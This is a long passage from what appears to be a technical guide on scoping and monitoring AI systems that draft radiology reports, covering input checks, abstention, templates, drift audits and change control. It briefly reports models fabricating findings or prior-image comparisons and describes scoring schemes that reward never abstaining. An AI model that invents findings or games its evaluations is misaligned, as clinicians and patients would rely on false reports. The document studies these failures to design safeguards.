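A specification can define most of a system's scope in a few lines. a2z Radiology AI says that a2z-Drafter looks for 182 findings on CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis, with or without contrast, in adults aged 18 and over. The company is not allowed to sell a2z-Drafter in the United States. It sells a different product there, which covers seven acute abdominal conditions, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to a2z Radiology AI for Unified-Triage*. A radiologist who moves to or from the United States therefore can't tell from the company's name what the software looks for.

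The wording of the intended use also matters. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* summarises a February 2026 discussion of intended purpose, the British term for intended use. The summary is not MHRA policy, and the two products discussed were a tool that writes up consultations and a health coach. Delegates listed verbs that tend to imply a medical purpose, including "assess", "diagnose" and "screen". They also thought that a product's actual function should count for more than its maker's stated intent, and that a disclaimer changes little.

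That view is easy to apply to drafting software. Software that writes "No pneumothorax" from an X-ray has assessed the image, even if the manufacturer says it "prepares text for the radiologist", a description that contains none of the listed verbs. Hospitals should insist that the statement names what the software assesses, because otherwise they have no list of findings for which to demand test results.

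The delegates also regarded "You have this disease" as medical advice, but not "You may have this disease". That distinction would be a poor way to limit a drafting system's scope, because a manufacturer could extend the scope to any untested finding by adding the word "possible".

A scope should also name the clinical setting. The Korean position statement *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Drafting of Chest X-Ray Reports* favoured drafting only for health screening. Each participating radiologist chose 60 chest X-rays from their own workplace, ten from each of six settings, and reviewed them with a drafting tool called KARA-CXR. The radiologists then rated 72 items in two rounds of a Delphi survey, a method for finding out where experts agree, and at least 70% of them agreed on 41. They were neutral on most questions about accuracy and integration into clinical work, and opposed using the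 tool without a radiologist.

Screening probably did better because most people who come for it are healthy, while an intensive care patient may have several tubes, a poor-quality image and a long series of earlier images. The survey recorded opinions about one early version, and ten cases per setting are too few to reveal an error that occurs once in a hundred reports. Even so, the survey is a good reason to treat the screening clinic and the emergency department as separate scopes and to test the system in each.

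### Five places to stop a draft

For example, a system might be limited to frontal chest X-rays of adults in the emergency department, and its manufacturer might have tested it for 40 findings that don't include rib fracture. The software can enforce this scope at five points, two of them before the drafting model runs.

The simplest check uses metadata, the labels stored with an image. Image files in the DICOM format, the standard for medical images, have fields for the type of machine, the body part, the view and the patient's date of birth. A few lines of code can use these fields to reject a knee X-ray or an image of a ten-year-old. The department usually has to come from the radiology information system (RIS), which holds the referral. The check misses wrongly labelled studies. If a radiographer picks "chest" from a menu for an abdominal X-ray, the study passes because its label is within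 scope. A check that accepts blank fields also treats a child with no recorded date of birth as an adult, but accepting them is a common temptation because it lets the system keep producing drafts.

In a second check, a separate model measures how much the image differs from those the developer used to train or test the system, and rejects it if the difference exceeds a threshold. This should catch the abdominal X-ray, but it is much less likely to catch an image that looks ordinary except in one place.

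For example, Mall and colleagues used an image generator to put an apple in a realistic chest X-ray, and Harrison.Rad 1.5 confidently identified it as a breast prosthesis. The model treated the image as genuine and gave the same answer when challenged. The company calls the error reasonable because an apple and an implant look somewhat alike on an X-ray. That is fair, but the same kind of error could occur in real scans, because a rare tumour or a new kind of implant can resemble something common just as closely.

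Mall and colleagues add that their system already rejects inputs it identifies as unlike its training data. They don't report how many unsuitable images this check rejects, how many ordinary ones it rejects by mistake, or whether it would have rejected the apple. Until they do, a hospital can't assume the company's check works.

The third point is the list of permitted findings. a2z-Drafter has the list built in, because it can report only 182 findings. A vision-language model can write about anything, so its developer has to restrict it, for instance by asking it about each listed finding in turn and building the draft only from the answers. Mistakes about listed findings still get through, and the model can still mistake something unlisted for a listed finding. If "breast prosthesis" is on the list, for example, the model could report an apple as one.

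Limiting reports to listed findings can also harm patients. If the model correctly detects a rib fracture but nobody has tested it for rib fractures, the software drops the finding, and the draft stays within its scope but omits a real injury. Harrison.ai complained about this when it said that manufacturers remove findings to get through review. The remedy is to test more findings rather than let untested ones through, because the manufacturer does not know how many of those are false.

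The fourth is abstention by the drafting model. In their brain MRI audit, Sabbaghziarani and colleagues included 70 images that were not brain scans (photographs and synthetic noise) to test whether models would decline to interpret them. They also counted how often the models' free-text answers contained abnormalities that the images did not support.

| Model | Appropriate abstention on non-brain images | Fabricated abnormalities in free text |
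|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.750 | 0.127 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.739 | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.629 | 0.097 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.589 | 0.031 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.504 | 0.061 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.368 | 0.084 |

Even the best model failed to abstain in a quarter of cases, on images that a layperson would recognise as wrong. MedGemma-4B, a medical version of Gemma-3-4B, abstained far less often than the original. In a separate task, it often accepted other images as brain MRIs. Medical training may have led it to find something medical in any input, though the training also changed other parts of the model. The Gemma models abstained most but also fabricated most, so a good result on one measure does not imply a good result on the other.

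Sabbaghziarani and colleagues call the abstention figures descriptive, and with 70 images the sampling error alone is about ten percentage points either way. The audit also tested small models rather than drafting products, and a metadata check would have stopped most of the photographs. It still supports a modest design rule, that the decision to draft a report should not depend only on the model that writes it. Adding a confidence score from the same model is not enough, because the apple image received a high score.

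Developers also have a reason to train models not to abstain. Mall and colleagues tested Harrison.Rad 1.5 on a simulated version of a retired British radiology examination in which a fully correct case earned two points and any other response earned none. Declining to answer therefore scored the same as a wrong answer, so a model could only gain by guessing. A developer who selects models by such scores will tend to get one that never declines.

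The last step is a filter that compares every statement in the finished text with the list. It would catch "Fracture of the left sixth rib", but it may well miss "The bones are unremarkable", which names no unlisted finding but means that there are no fractures in the chest. The filter also needs a rule for handling the sentences it catches. Deleting a sentence can leave the impression section referring to a fracture that the findings no longer mention, and it hides that the model reported something unusual. It is safer to withhold the whole draft and tell the radiologist why.

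### Absent or never assessed

Even when all of these checks work perfectly, the draft can still omit any mention of the ribs. The reader then can't tell from the text whether the software looked for a fracture and found none or never looked.

Radiologists also leave things out of their reports. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, a study of emergency chest X-rays, the median report length was 5 words for radiologists, 10 for AIRead and 275 for MedGemma. A five-word report doesn't mention the ribs, but the emergency physician can assume that the radiologist looked at the whole image. The physician has no basis for assuming this about software that assesses only 40 findings. Longer drafts don't solve the problem, because someone needs to have tested each additional "normal" statement.

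The ambiguity matters more for some patients than for others. Suppose a system detects 60% of rib fractures and has a specificity of 98% (both figures invented). The last two columns show the chance that the patient has a fracture when the draft mentions none.

| Patients | Share with a rib fracture | Software looked for fractures | Software never looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All emergency chest X-rays | 2% | 0.8% | 2% |
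| Patients with chest pain after a fall | 20% | 9.3% | 20% |

For the first group, the radiologist loses little by misunderstanding why the report doesn't mention a finding. For the second, a radiologist who assumes the system looked and found nothing, when it never looked, will estimate the risk at less than half its true value. Even if the radiologist understands the omission correctly, the chance that the finding is present is still 9.3%, far above the 2% that the calibration requirement allows for a plain "No".

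The Royal College of Radiologists' draft standards sensibly say that the AI platform should send a declaration with every result, listing the abnormalities the software evaluated in that study and its sensitivity and specificity for each. The hospital's image archive (PACS) must be able to display the declaration. The college would also accept counts of true and false results in place of percentages. Hospitals should ask for the counts, because a sensitivity of 90% may mean finding 9 fractures out of 10 or 900 out of 1,000, and in the first case the true sensitivity could plausibly be below 60%.

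The declaration for a2z-Drafter would contain 182 findings with two numbers each, and no radiologist will read 364 numbers for every scan. The college prefers coded data to a PDF, so the reporting software could pick out the few gaps that matter for a given patient, such as ribs after a fall. Free-text drafting is harder because a model that can mention thousands of findings has no natural list to declare. The manufacturer has to create one and restrict the draft to it.

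### The template that fills every gap

Report templates can undo these limits. Mall and colleagues tested how well four models follow a template, using a history of shortness of breath and a chest X-ray that showed lung scarring. The template had headings for lungs, pleura, heart and mediastinum, and skeleton, plus optional ones for devices, abdomen and soft tissue. The models had to "give the typical normal statement used in a radiology report" for any region without a positive finding.

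As instructed, Harrison.Rad 1.5 wrote that the visible bones were intact, "with no acute fracture or destructive lesion". The three general-purpose models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, also added lines denying an acute fracture or other acute bone abnormality. These statements may all be true, but the instruction only lets a model report an abnormality in the skeleton or state that it is normal. A model that cannot detect rib fractures would have to state that the skeleton is normal, which reports fractures as absent when they were never assessed.

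Mall and colleagues were testing whether the models would drop optional headings that did not apply. By that standard, Harrison.Rad 1.5 and GPT-5.4 did best, and the line "Soft Tissue: Unremarkable" from Claude Opus 4.7 was redundant. The company has a point, since padding makes a report slower to read. But dropping a heading makes the report's scope ambiguous. If there is no line about devices, the reader can't tell whether the patient has none or the model missed them. The template mirrors one used in the company's production software, so the problem goes beyond a single test prompt.

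A template can offer a third option, "not assessed by the software". In another example, a draft from Harrison.Rad 1.5 came close to this by including a warning that incomplete images of the lung bases might limit the assessment there. The reporting system could then block signing until the radiologist has replaced each such line with their own reading. This takes time, and with ten of these lines in every draft, the radiologist would soon replace them without looking at the images. The option therefore suits a system with a few known gaps, since one with many isn't ready to draft whole reports.

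### Software that accepts any model

Some products let the hospital choose the model. In June, HOPPR (2026) launched one called Presto, which works inside the reporting program PowerScribe. A radiology practice can select any vision-language model, whether commercial, openly available or its own, and Presto puts that model's findings into the radiologist's existing template. It also copies measurements from ultrasound worksheets and scanned documents. Copying measurements raises few questions of scope, because the radiologist can check the number against the worksheet.

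For findings that come from images, it is unclear whose intended use applies. HOPPR's announcement gives neither an intended use nor a regulatory status for Presto. If the practice connects a detection product such as DeepHealth's, the clearance covers marks on an image, and nobody has claimed that it covers sentences in a report. An openly available model may have no intended use in patients. Harrison.ai, for example, releases Harrison.Rad 1.5 for research and forbids its use in patient care. If the practice builds its own model, the only statement of intended use is its own. None of the makers has tested the combined system.

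Templates make this worse because many radiologists keep ones with normal text already filled in. If a template contains "No acute fracture" and the model assesses only the lungs, the line stays in the draft and looks like a result. Switching to another model changes which findings are assessed without updating the template.

The FDA raised this difficulty in its August discussion paper. The agency aims to issue formal guidance, including narrower documents on particular topics, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In the meantime, a hospital can settle the matter by contract. One named company should state an intended use for the complete draft, with a particular model and template, and the hospital should treat any other combination as a new product. This removes much of the flexibility that HOPPR advertises, and a practice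 that wants to keep that flexibility has to do the manufacturer's testing itself.

### Scope creep and the cost of refusing

A system's scope can widen without anyone deciding that it should. The Royal College of Radiologists calls this "scope creep" and warns that it could worsen performance and harm patients. Delegates at the MHRA workshop suggested that manufacturers watch for it in their own performance data and in outside signals such as customer reviews, with the health system and outside clinicians acting as "smoke detectors". They also saw warning signs in product features such as deeper integration with patient records or the use of an individual's test results.

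A drafting system is being used outside its scope when a department that was never part of the tests begins to receive drafts, when a radiologist praises its work on children, who are outside the scope, or when an engineer adds the patient's blood results to the input. The hospital can find most of these cases by counting drafts each month by age, body part and department. This is separate from tracking changes in the mix of patients within the scope.

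The delegates wanted technical barriers against such use because disclaimers are too weak, but they noted that strong barriers could make a product less attractive and push people towards general-purpose models that have none. The workshop report has no data on how often this happens. In radiology, users of a system that often refuses are more likely to ask for a looser threshold or stop opening the drafts than to switch to a general-purpose model.

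An image check can be worth using even if it rejects many more suitable studies than unsuitable ones. Suppose that 10 in 10,000 studies are unsuitable despite correct labels, and that the check catches 90% of them and wrongly rejects 2% of the rest. It stops 9 unsuitable studies and about 200 suitable ones. If a draft saves 14 seconds, as AIRead's did on average, losing 200 drafts adds about 47 minutes to radiologists' work. Nine misleading drafts could easily do more harm than that. With a wrong rejection rate of 20%, the loss is nearly eight hours, and it is much less clear that the check is worthwhile.

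Besides taking time, wrong rejections probably fall most heavily on patients whose images look unusual, such as those too ill to stand, who also stand to gain most from a second look. A rejection can also delay the reading. Under the Royal College of Radiologists' draft standards, the AI platform tells the radiology information system when its analysis is complete, and this message moves the study into the radiologist's worklist. The standards describe no message for a study that the software has rejected. If the software stops without sending one, a patient with a collapsed lung could wait in a queue that nobody is reading, which is worse than a bad draft.

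Developers can also use refusals to get around every other requirement. If a study counts as out of scope whenever the image check rejects it, a developer can reach any accuracy target by rejecting difficult studies. The scope therefore has to depend on facts known before the software analyses the image, such as age, view and department. Any refusal within that scope counts against the system.

### A scope requirement in full

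The version below is for the emergency department system described earlier. The numbers are illustrative.

This requirement covers draft reports on frontal chest X-rays of adults in the emergency department. The intended-use statement lists these limits and every finding the manufacturer has tested. For each finding, it gives the number of patients with and without the finding in the test, and how many in each group the system classified correctly. One named company is responsible for the complete draft, including any template text.

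The software drafts a report only if the records show an adult, a frontal chest view and a referral from the emergency department. A missing entry counts as a mismatch. Testers change or remove one of these entries in each of 300 studies, and none of those studies may lead to a draft. To test the software's check of the image itself, they take 100 chest X-rays of children, 100 abdominal X-rays and 100 side views of the chest, and label them all as frontal chest X-rays of adults. In each group, the upper 95% confidence bound on the share of images that lead to a draft must be at most 5%, which allows one draft in 100.

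The draft may state only that a listed finding is present, possible, unlikely or absent, in the wording the calibration requirement specifies. It may not use general phrases such as "bones unremarkable". For the ribs, and for any other region with an important untested finding, the draft contains the line "not assessed by the software", and the reporting system blocks signing until the radiologist has replaced that line. If the text filter detects an unlisted finding, the software withholds the draft and shows the radiologist the reason. Two radiologists check 300 drafts, 100 of them from patients with a rib fracture. None of the drafts may contain a statement about an unlisted finding. With each draft, the image archive displays the findings the software evaluated and the test results for each.

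Testers also run the system on 1,000 consecutive studies that meet the conditions on age, view and department. At most 5% of these may end without a draft, whatever the reason. Every study without a draft reaches the radiologist's worklist as quickly as one with a draft, with the reason for the refusal.

The manufacturer runs all the tests before launch and after every change to the model, the prompt, the template or the surrounding software. The hospital repeats the tests of labels and worklist delivery on its own systems, and each month it counts the drafts by age, view and department. If the system fails a test, or the count shows a draft outside the scope, the head of radiology switches off drafting the same day and keeps it off until the manufacturer finds the cause and the system passes again.

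## Making a fall in performance visible

A study can pass every scope check and still get a worse draft than expected from testing. Performance can degrade within a single case because the archive doesn't deliver the prior study, an image fails to load, the model runs out of time, or a smaller fallback model writes the text when the manufacturer's servers are busy. The next patient's draft may be fine. Performance can also degrade over time, across the drafts as a whole, because the hospital has bought a new scanner, a new clinic sends different patients, or the manufacturer has changed the model or its prompt.

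Fluent text can hide a fall in performance. With last month's image, the draft for the woman with the cough might read "New opacity in the right lower lobe". Without it, the draft might read "Opacity in the right lower lobe". Both are good radiology prose, but the second doesn't show that the model never received the earlier image. Some models also invent missing information. MAIRA-2, for example, mentioned comparisons when it had no prior image.

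A fall in performance can be hard to notice. Suppose that after an update, the AI's drafts omit 10% of pneumothoraces instead of 5%. A radiologist who sees two pneumothoraces a week would come across one extra omission about every ten weeks, and would have no reason to connect it with the update.

### What to show and what to block

The software's logs record facts that don't appear in the draft's text, such as which images and prior studies arrived and which model wrote the draft. A specification should require the software to act on these facts. The software can show a reduced draft if the radiologist can see what is missing and supply it. It should block the draft if the missing part could affect any sentence, or if nobody has tested the system in that state.

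| Event | Effect on the draft | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has no prior | No comparison is possible | Show the draft with "Comparison: none" |
| The archive lists a prior but did not deliver it | "Opacity" instead of "New opacity" | Show the draft and name the missing prior; block it if it contains a comparison |
| The clinical history is missing | The draft may not answer the referring doctor's question | Show the draft with a notice |
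| One of two images fails to load | The draft describes only the other, which may cut off the lung bases | Block |
| The model times out | The text stops early, perhaps before the last findings | Block |
| A fallback model writes the draft | Normal-looking text with an unknown error rate | Block, unless that model has passed all the tests itself |

Many products would show "no prior available" in both of the first two cases, but the radiologist needs to tell them apart. If the archive lists a prior, the radiologist can open it and make the comparison. If half of all emergency patients have no prior and each absence triggers a warning banner, radiologists will soon stop noticing the banners. The draft should therefore report routine absences in the comparison line and keep banners for faults.

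This information could go in the completion message that moves a study into the worklist under the Royal College of Radiologists' draft standards. The message uses HL7, a common format for messages between hospital systems, and its ORC-5 field contains the letter A. In the HL7 code table, A means "some but not all results available", which suits a study that has an AI result but no signed report.

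The letter is the same whether the software had two images and three priors or one image and a fallback model. "Analysis complete" therefore means only that the software has finished. Without waiting for a new code, a hospital could require the AI platform's results to include fields for the images used, the priors received and the version of each component. The reporting software could then apply the table automatically.

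The information system also needs a timer that releases the study after, say, ten minutes, in case a timeout produces no message. The college suggests that a radiologist who has already reported the study when the AI result arrives may want to look at the images again and amend the report. When the late result is a draft report, it is simpler to keep the text off the screen and save it for an audit.

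Logs don't reveal errors in a draft when all the data arrived. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* describes one possible check, in which a group of separate models estimates how far to trust each result from a commercial detector of bleeding in the skull. The check needs no access to the detector's internal workings, and the researchers tested it on 2,919 studies. This approach is manageable for one yes-or-no finding, but for a draft that covers 40 findings, the hospital would need a second set of detectors as broad as the product, and somebody would have to test those too.

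### Signals of a slower decline

The cheapest way to monitor drafts over time is to have software compare each one with the signed report, which costs almost nothing. But the draft influences the signed report, because radiologists tend to accept what is already written. The comparison can therefore be badly misleading, as an invented example shows.

| | Before an update | A year after |
|---|---|---|
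| Drafts with a serious error | 2% | 4% |
| Share of these errors that radiologists miss | 30% | 65% |
| Drafts that the radiologist corrects | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Signed reports with a serious error | 0.6% | 2.6% |

The hospital's dashboard would show a flat line at 1.4% while the share of patients with a seriously wrong report more than quadrupled. If radiologists had missed even more errors, agreement would have gone up.

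Counting radiologists' edits has the same weakness, and many edits only change the style. MHRA's *Phase 2 Candidate Case Studies for publication* describes how NHS England tried it in a project related to Safe Summarisation, its tool for summarising hospital notes. The team measured edit depth, the number of changes a user makes before accepting a summary. Fewer edits can mean that the summaries have improved or that tired users have stopped checking. More edits probably mean worse summaries, and the measure did pick up one model change that users disliked. A radiology department would learn more from an edit log that separates left-right corrections, deleted findings and added findings. For example, if radiologists suddenly start deleting pacemakers from draft reports the day after an update, those edits are unlikely to be stylistic.

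To remove the bias, the hospital has to hide some drafts. An audit of pneumothorax detection that the Royal College of Radiologists describes in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) begins in shadow mode, where the software runs but clinicians don't see its results. After launch, a hospital can continue this on a small scale by choosing 50 studies a month at random and hiding each draft until the radiologist has signed a report written without it. If a draft saves 14 seconds, as AIRead's did, this adds about 12 minutes of radiologists' time a month. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests a similar check for software that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, in which radiologists report a random selection of them. Comparing a draft with the radiologist's report still misses any error they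 share, such as an overlooked nodule, so an auditor has to look at the images even when the two agree.

For fixed test cases, the hospital or manufacturer keeps a set of studies with known answers and runs them again after every update. Because both versions draft from the same images, the comparison needs fewer cases than one between different patients. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an audit that ran the old and new versions of software for measuring lung nodules on the same CT scans after an update. The two versions gave different nodule counts in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the difference in size was large enough to change the follow-up. The audit could detect this important change without establishing which version was right.

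Testers of a drafting system should also run the old version twice, because the same model can word a draft differently each time, and this variation may account for some of the disagreement between versions. The developer must not have access to the fixed test cases, or it may tune the model to them. Because the images never change, fixed cases can't reveal the effect of a new scanner or a new group of patients.

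Those changes appear first in the inputs and outputs. The hospital can count the studies from each scanner, the patients' ages, the share of drafts with a comparison, and how often each finding appears. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (2026) proposes comparing these measures with a baseline from the start of deployment, because nobody has to establish the right answer first. The measures also reveal changes quickly. If 10% of 3,000 monthly drafts normally mention an effusion, chance alone will move that share by about half a percentage point, so a rise to 12% stands out within a month.

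The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast-screening site that noticed such a shift. After a routine upgrade of the mammography system's software, the AI tool flagged nearly 50% of studies for recall, three times as many as before. The upgrade had altered the contrast and processing of the images, while the AI tool itself had not changed. A new threshold for the upgraded system brought the recall rate back down.

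Counting the findings in AI drafts doesn't show whether the drafts are wrong, since a rise in effusions may only reflect more illness in winter. The counts can stay level even when the drafts fail. For example, if a new scanner mirrored every image, the drafts would put findings on the wrong side, but the totals might barely change. Counts can also trigger false alarms. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* mentions control limits, a method from manufacturing that defines a normal range for each measure. With limits at three standard deviations, a hospital that tracked weekly counts of 40 types of finding would get five or six false alarms a year by chance, even without seasonal changes.

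### How many reports an audit needs

Only an expert who checks drafts against images can measure the error rate itself. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether serious errors have risen from 2% of drafts to 4%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a rise and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of reports it must audit in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

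where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. With 0.02 and 0.04, n is about 1,140. A hospital that audits 50 reports a month needs 23 months to collect them before the change and another 23 months afterwards. If an update on 1 January 2027 doubled the error rate, the hospital could expect its evidence on 1 December 2028. At 3,000 drafts a month, about 1,380 more drafts would have contained a serious error by then than at the old rate. The manufacturer would probably have updated the software several more times too, so the second period would mix several versions.

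The hospital could do the second audit all at once, but at three minutes a report it would take a radiologist 57 hours. Most departments would do better to set an alarm than to seek proof. If 2% of drafts contain a serious error, 50 audited drafts will include one such draft on average. The table shows how often the hospital would find four or more such drafts.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of four or more in 50 drafts | Average wait for an alarm |
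|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% | 56 months |
| 4% | 14% | 7 months |
| 10% | 75% | 1 to 2 months |

A rule of four would raise a false alarm about once every five years and would catch a disaster quickly. It would take seven months on average to catch a doubling, and sometimes much longer. Fifty audits a month are worth doing to catch disasters, but a specification shouldn't present them as a way to detect a doubling promptly.

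Which drafts a hospital audits matters as much as how many. Suppose a hospital has ten scanners that each produce a tenth of the studies. Serious errors appear in 20% of the drafts from one new scanner and 2% of the drafts from the other nine. The overall rate is then 3.8%, which looks like a modest rise across all the scanners. A random monthly audit of 50 drafts would include only about five from the new scanner. If the hospital instead audits 50 drafts from each new scanner in its first week, it is almost certain to find four or more serious errors. The input counts show when such an audit is due.

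Auditors also have to keep using the same definition of a serious error. If a lenient auditor replaces a strict one, the measured rate of serious errors can halve even though the drafts are no better.

### Monitoring guidance and registries

Hospitals often monitor AI through informal feedback, occasional audits and incident reports, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe more extensive monitoring of 17 algorithms that the Mayo Clinic built and put into use in its own radiology practice, and note that few such accounts exist. Even less has been published about monitoring systems that draft reports. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, a study of drafts in clinical use, found that radiologists documented their readings more efficiently without a loss of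 clinical quality, but it leaves drift to future long-term research.

The Royal College of Radiologists' monitoring guidance, published in March 2026, sets out four steps. The department lists its AI devices, decides what to monitor, collects the data and acts when something goes wrong. The department should also name one person responsible for monitoring, who reports regularly to the clinical director. The guidance groups what to monitor under people (whether staff use the tool as intended), process (whether the tool handles every relevant study promptly) and product (whether the tool's findings are accurate).

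The guidance leaves each hospital to decide the size and frequency of its audits and the thresholds for action. The only example threshold it gives is a rise in disagreement between the AI and radiologists on pneumothorax from 3% to 8% over two audit cycles, which could prompt a review of the cases and closer monitoring. Detecting that rise with the same certainty as before takes about 325 cases in each cycle. With 100 cases in each, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five. That may be acceptable for starting a review, but a gap measured on so few cases would be a poor reason to switch a system off.

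It isn't clear whether the guidance applies to drafting. It covers AI that analyses images but excludes large language model tools, and a vision-language model fits both descriptions. The college's draft standards, which discuss reports written by language models, refer readers to this guidance for monitoring. A hospital can apply the guidance anyway, with a more detailed inventory. The inventory, which British law requires for software that helps interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation, records the current version and the year it was installed. To connect a run of errors with an update, the hospital also needs the exact date and the versions of the prompt and report template.

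In the United States, the American College of Radiology's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026) announces guidance that practices should test AI locally before use, monitor it for drift and decide in advance when to switch it off. The college's registry, Assess-AI, lets a practice compare its AI results with those of other sites. According to the college's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a language model extracts findings from each radiology report, and the registry counts how often they match the AI's result. The college calls these findings "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked them. The registry also tracks scanners, protocols and software versions.

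A registry could solve the problem of audit size. If 23 hospitals each audited 50 drafts from the same new version, they would have 1,150 within a month. Assess-AI doesn't do this for drafting systems yet, and the uses it lists are single findings and measurements, such as pneumothorax, pleural effusion and bone age. If the college added drafts and kept the same method, it would be comparing drafts with final reports that those drafts had influenced, and a product would score well if radiologists rarely corrected its errors. The national dashboard also pools all vendors, according to the American College of Radiology's *Assess AI Report User Guide*, so a fault in one product might not show in the average. A registry for drafting would need separate results for each product and version, and at least some reports that radiologists wrote without seeing the draft.

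### Changes agreed in advance

Updates are the one cause of degradation that the manufacturer controls. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer agrees with the regulator or certifier which changes it may make, how it will test them and what effect they should have. It can then make those changes without a new review each time. The FDA suggested this alternative when it refused the Harrison.ai petition.

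NHS England tested such a plan on Safe Summarisation in the second phase of the MHRA's trials. The tool uses a language model to turn the notes from a patient's hospital stay into a structured summary, which a clinician checks. All the notes in the test were synthetic. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), the plan covered changes to the prompt, the reference material, the underlying model and the monitoring itself. Each type of change had its own trigger, evidence requirements and human sign-off, and a change that missed its thresholds could not go ahead. Templeman-Coleman (2026), in *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA’s AI Airlock*, adds that monitoring data would both trigger changes and be used to check their results.

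In the first scenario, the team replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another language model scored both models' summaries, and the team compared the scores with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two distributions differ. The new model's summaries were more complete and more concise but less readable, apparently because they packed in more information. The team had said beforehand that no measure should get significantly worse, so the new model failed by that criterion, but the team treated the drop as a signal that people have to interpret. That is sensible as a clinical judgement, but a plan doesn't constrain the manufacturer if its thresholds can be set aside whenever a result looks harmless. The MHRA more usefully concludes that thresholds should reflect clinical importance, because a statistical test can flag a trivial change and miss a dangerous one.

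Prompt changes also had measurable effects. Telling the model it was a senior consultant made the summaries more complete, and telling it it was an administrative assistant made them more readable. A few sentences at the start of the prompt made these differences, which is a good reason to test prompt edits as strictly as a new model.

In the third and most worrying scenario, halfway through four weeks of notes, the testers introduced a disease that the model had never encountered. None of the scores changed. The model could infer enough from the surrounding text to write a plausible summary, and the judge had no more information about the disease than the model did. Completeness fell only when the testers removed the symptoms and other context from the notes. The team acknowledges that it forced this result, since the model then had less to summarise. It concludes that watching for unexpected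 inputs and getting fast feedback from users would work better.

The judge was unreliable in other ways. When the team ran the same notes through the summariser and the judge 500 times, the completeness scores varied widely. Nobody had calibrated the judge against clinicians, either. The team therefore used 49 questions based on what clinicians expect a good summary to contain. A language model answers each question once from the notes and once from the summary, and software compares the answers. Radiologists could write a similar list for chest X-rays, with questions like "Is there a pneumothorax, and on which side?", but the reference answers would have to come from people who had looked at the images.

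A change plan also needs a way to reverse an update. NHS England's plan includes returning to an earlier version or to summaries written manually, but it also includes replacing models when their suppliers stop supporting them. By then, the earlier version may no longer exist. A hospital's contract should guarantee that the previous version stays available for some months after each update.

Draft UK regulations from 2026 provide for change plans only where an approved body (the British counterpart of a notified body) oversees the product. NHS England intends to self-certify Safe Summarisation in Class I, the lowest class, where those provisions don't apply. A drafting system that needs an approved body's certificate could use such a plan.

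### Triggers, actions and who hears of them

A degradation requirement must cover faults in single cases, planned changes and slow decline. The example below applies to draft reports on frontal chest X-rays of adults in the emergency department, and its numbers are illustrative.

The software records the images and priors it received for each draft, along with the versions of the model, prompt, template and surrounding software. Each month it picks 50 studies at random and hides their drafts until the radiologist has signed a report written without them. A second radiologist then checks these drafts against the images and counts the errors that could change treatment.

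| Trigger | Action | Who is told |
|---|---|---|
| An image fails to load, the model stops early, or an untested model or version writes the text | The software withholds the draft and sends the study to the worklist at once | The radiologist, on screen, with the reason |
| The archive lists a prior that did not arrive | The software names the missing prior, and withholds the draft if it contains a comparison | The radiologist, on screen |
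| No completion message within ten minutes of the examination | The information system moves the study to the worklist, and any late draft stays hidden | The radiologist, on screen |
| More than 5% of a day's studies have one of these faults | The IT team looks for the cause the same day, and drafting stops if the fault continues the next day | The head of radiology and the manufacturer |
| The manufacturer plans to change the model, prompt, template or other software | The manufacturer repeats all the tests, and the hospital runs 600 fixed cases through both versions; the old version stays in use until the new one passes | The head of radiology, 30 days ahead; every radiologist, on the day of the change |
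| A new scanner or new image-processing software comes into use | The hospital audits 50 hidden drafts from it before radiologists see any, and keeps drafting off for that scanner if four or more contain a serious error | The head of radiology and the manufacturer |
| The share of drafts that mention a finding leaves its normal range for two weeks running | A radiologist reviews 50 recent drafts that mention the finding and 50 that don't | The person responsible for monitoring |
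| The monthly audit finds four or more serious errors | The head of radiology switches off drafting the same day | All radiologists, the referring departments and the manufacturer; the regulator if a patient came to harm or nearly did |

The new version passes the fixed cases if it makes no greater number of serious errors than the old one and no new error that could endanger a life.

After a failed monthly audit, the software may continue to run in shadow mode. Drafting resumes once the manufacturer has explained and corrected the fault and an audit of 400 hidden drafts has found no more than 12 serious errors. A system with a true serious-error rate of 2% would pass about 94% of the time. One with a rate of 4% would still pass about one time in five, so the monthly audits continue after the restart.

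## Whole-report scores used as pass marks

A radiologist who takes three minutes per report would need 150 hours to audit all 3,000 drafts from one month. Software can compare the same drafts with the signed reports in about half an hour on two consumer graphics cards, at the speed that Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) report for their own scoring tool in *RadMatch*. The software gives each draft a score, and developers use the average to choose between versions, compare themselves with competitors and guide further training. A specification could also set a pass mark, such as an average of at least 0.8. How well the pass mark protects patients depends on how the software calculates the scores.

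### From shared words to counted errors

The oldest scores come from research on translation and summarising. BLEU counts the short runs of words that a draft shares with the radiologist's original report. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. Neither measures what the words mean. Mall's *Fluent but wrong* describes a spine imaging study for which a model correctly answered "Cervical spondylosis" (wear in the neck). The answer scored zero on both measures because the original report was long and used different words.

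RadGraph F1 compares content instead. A small language model extracts entities (findings and body parts) from both texts, along with the relations between them, such as an opacity being located in a lobe. For each type of item,

F1 = 2 × matches / (items in the draft + items in the original).

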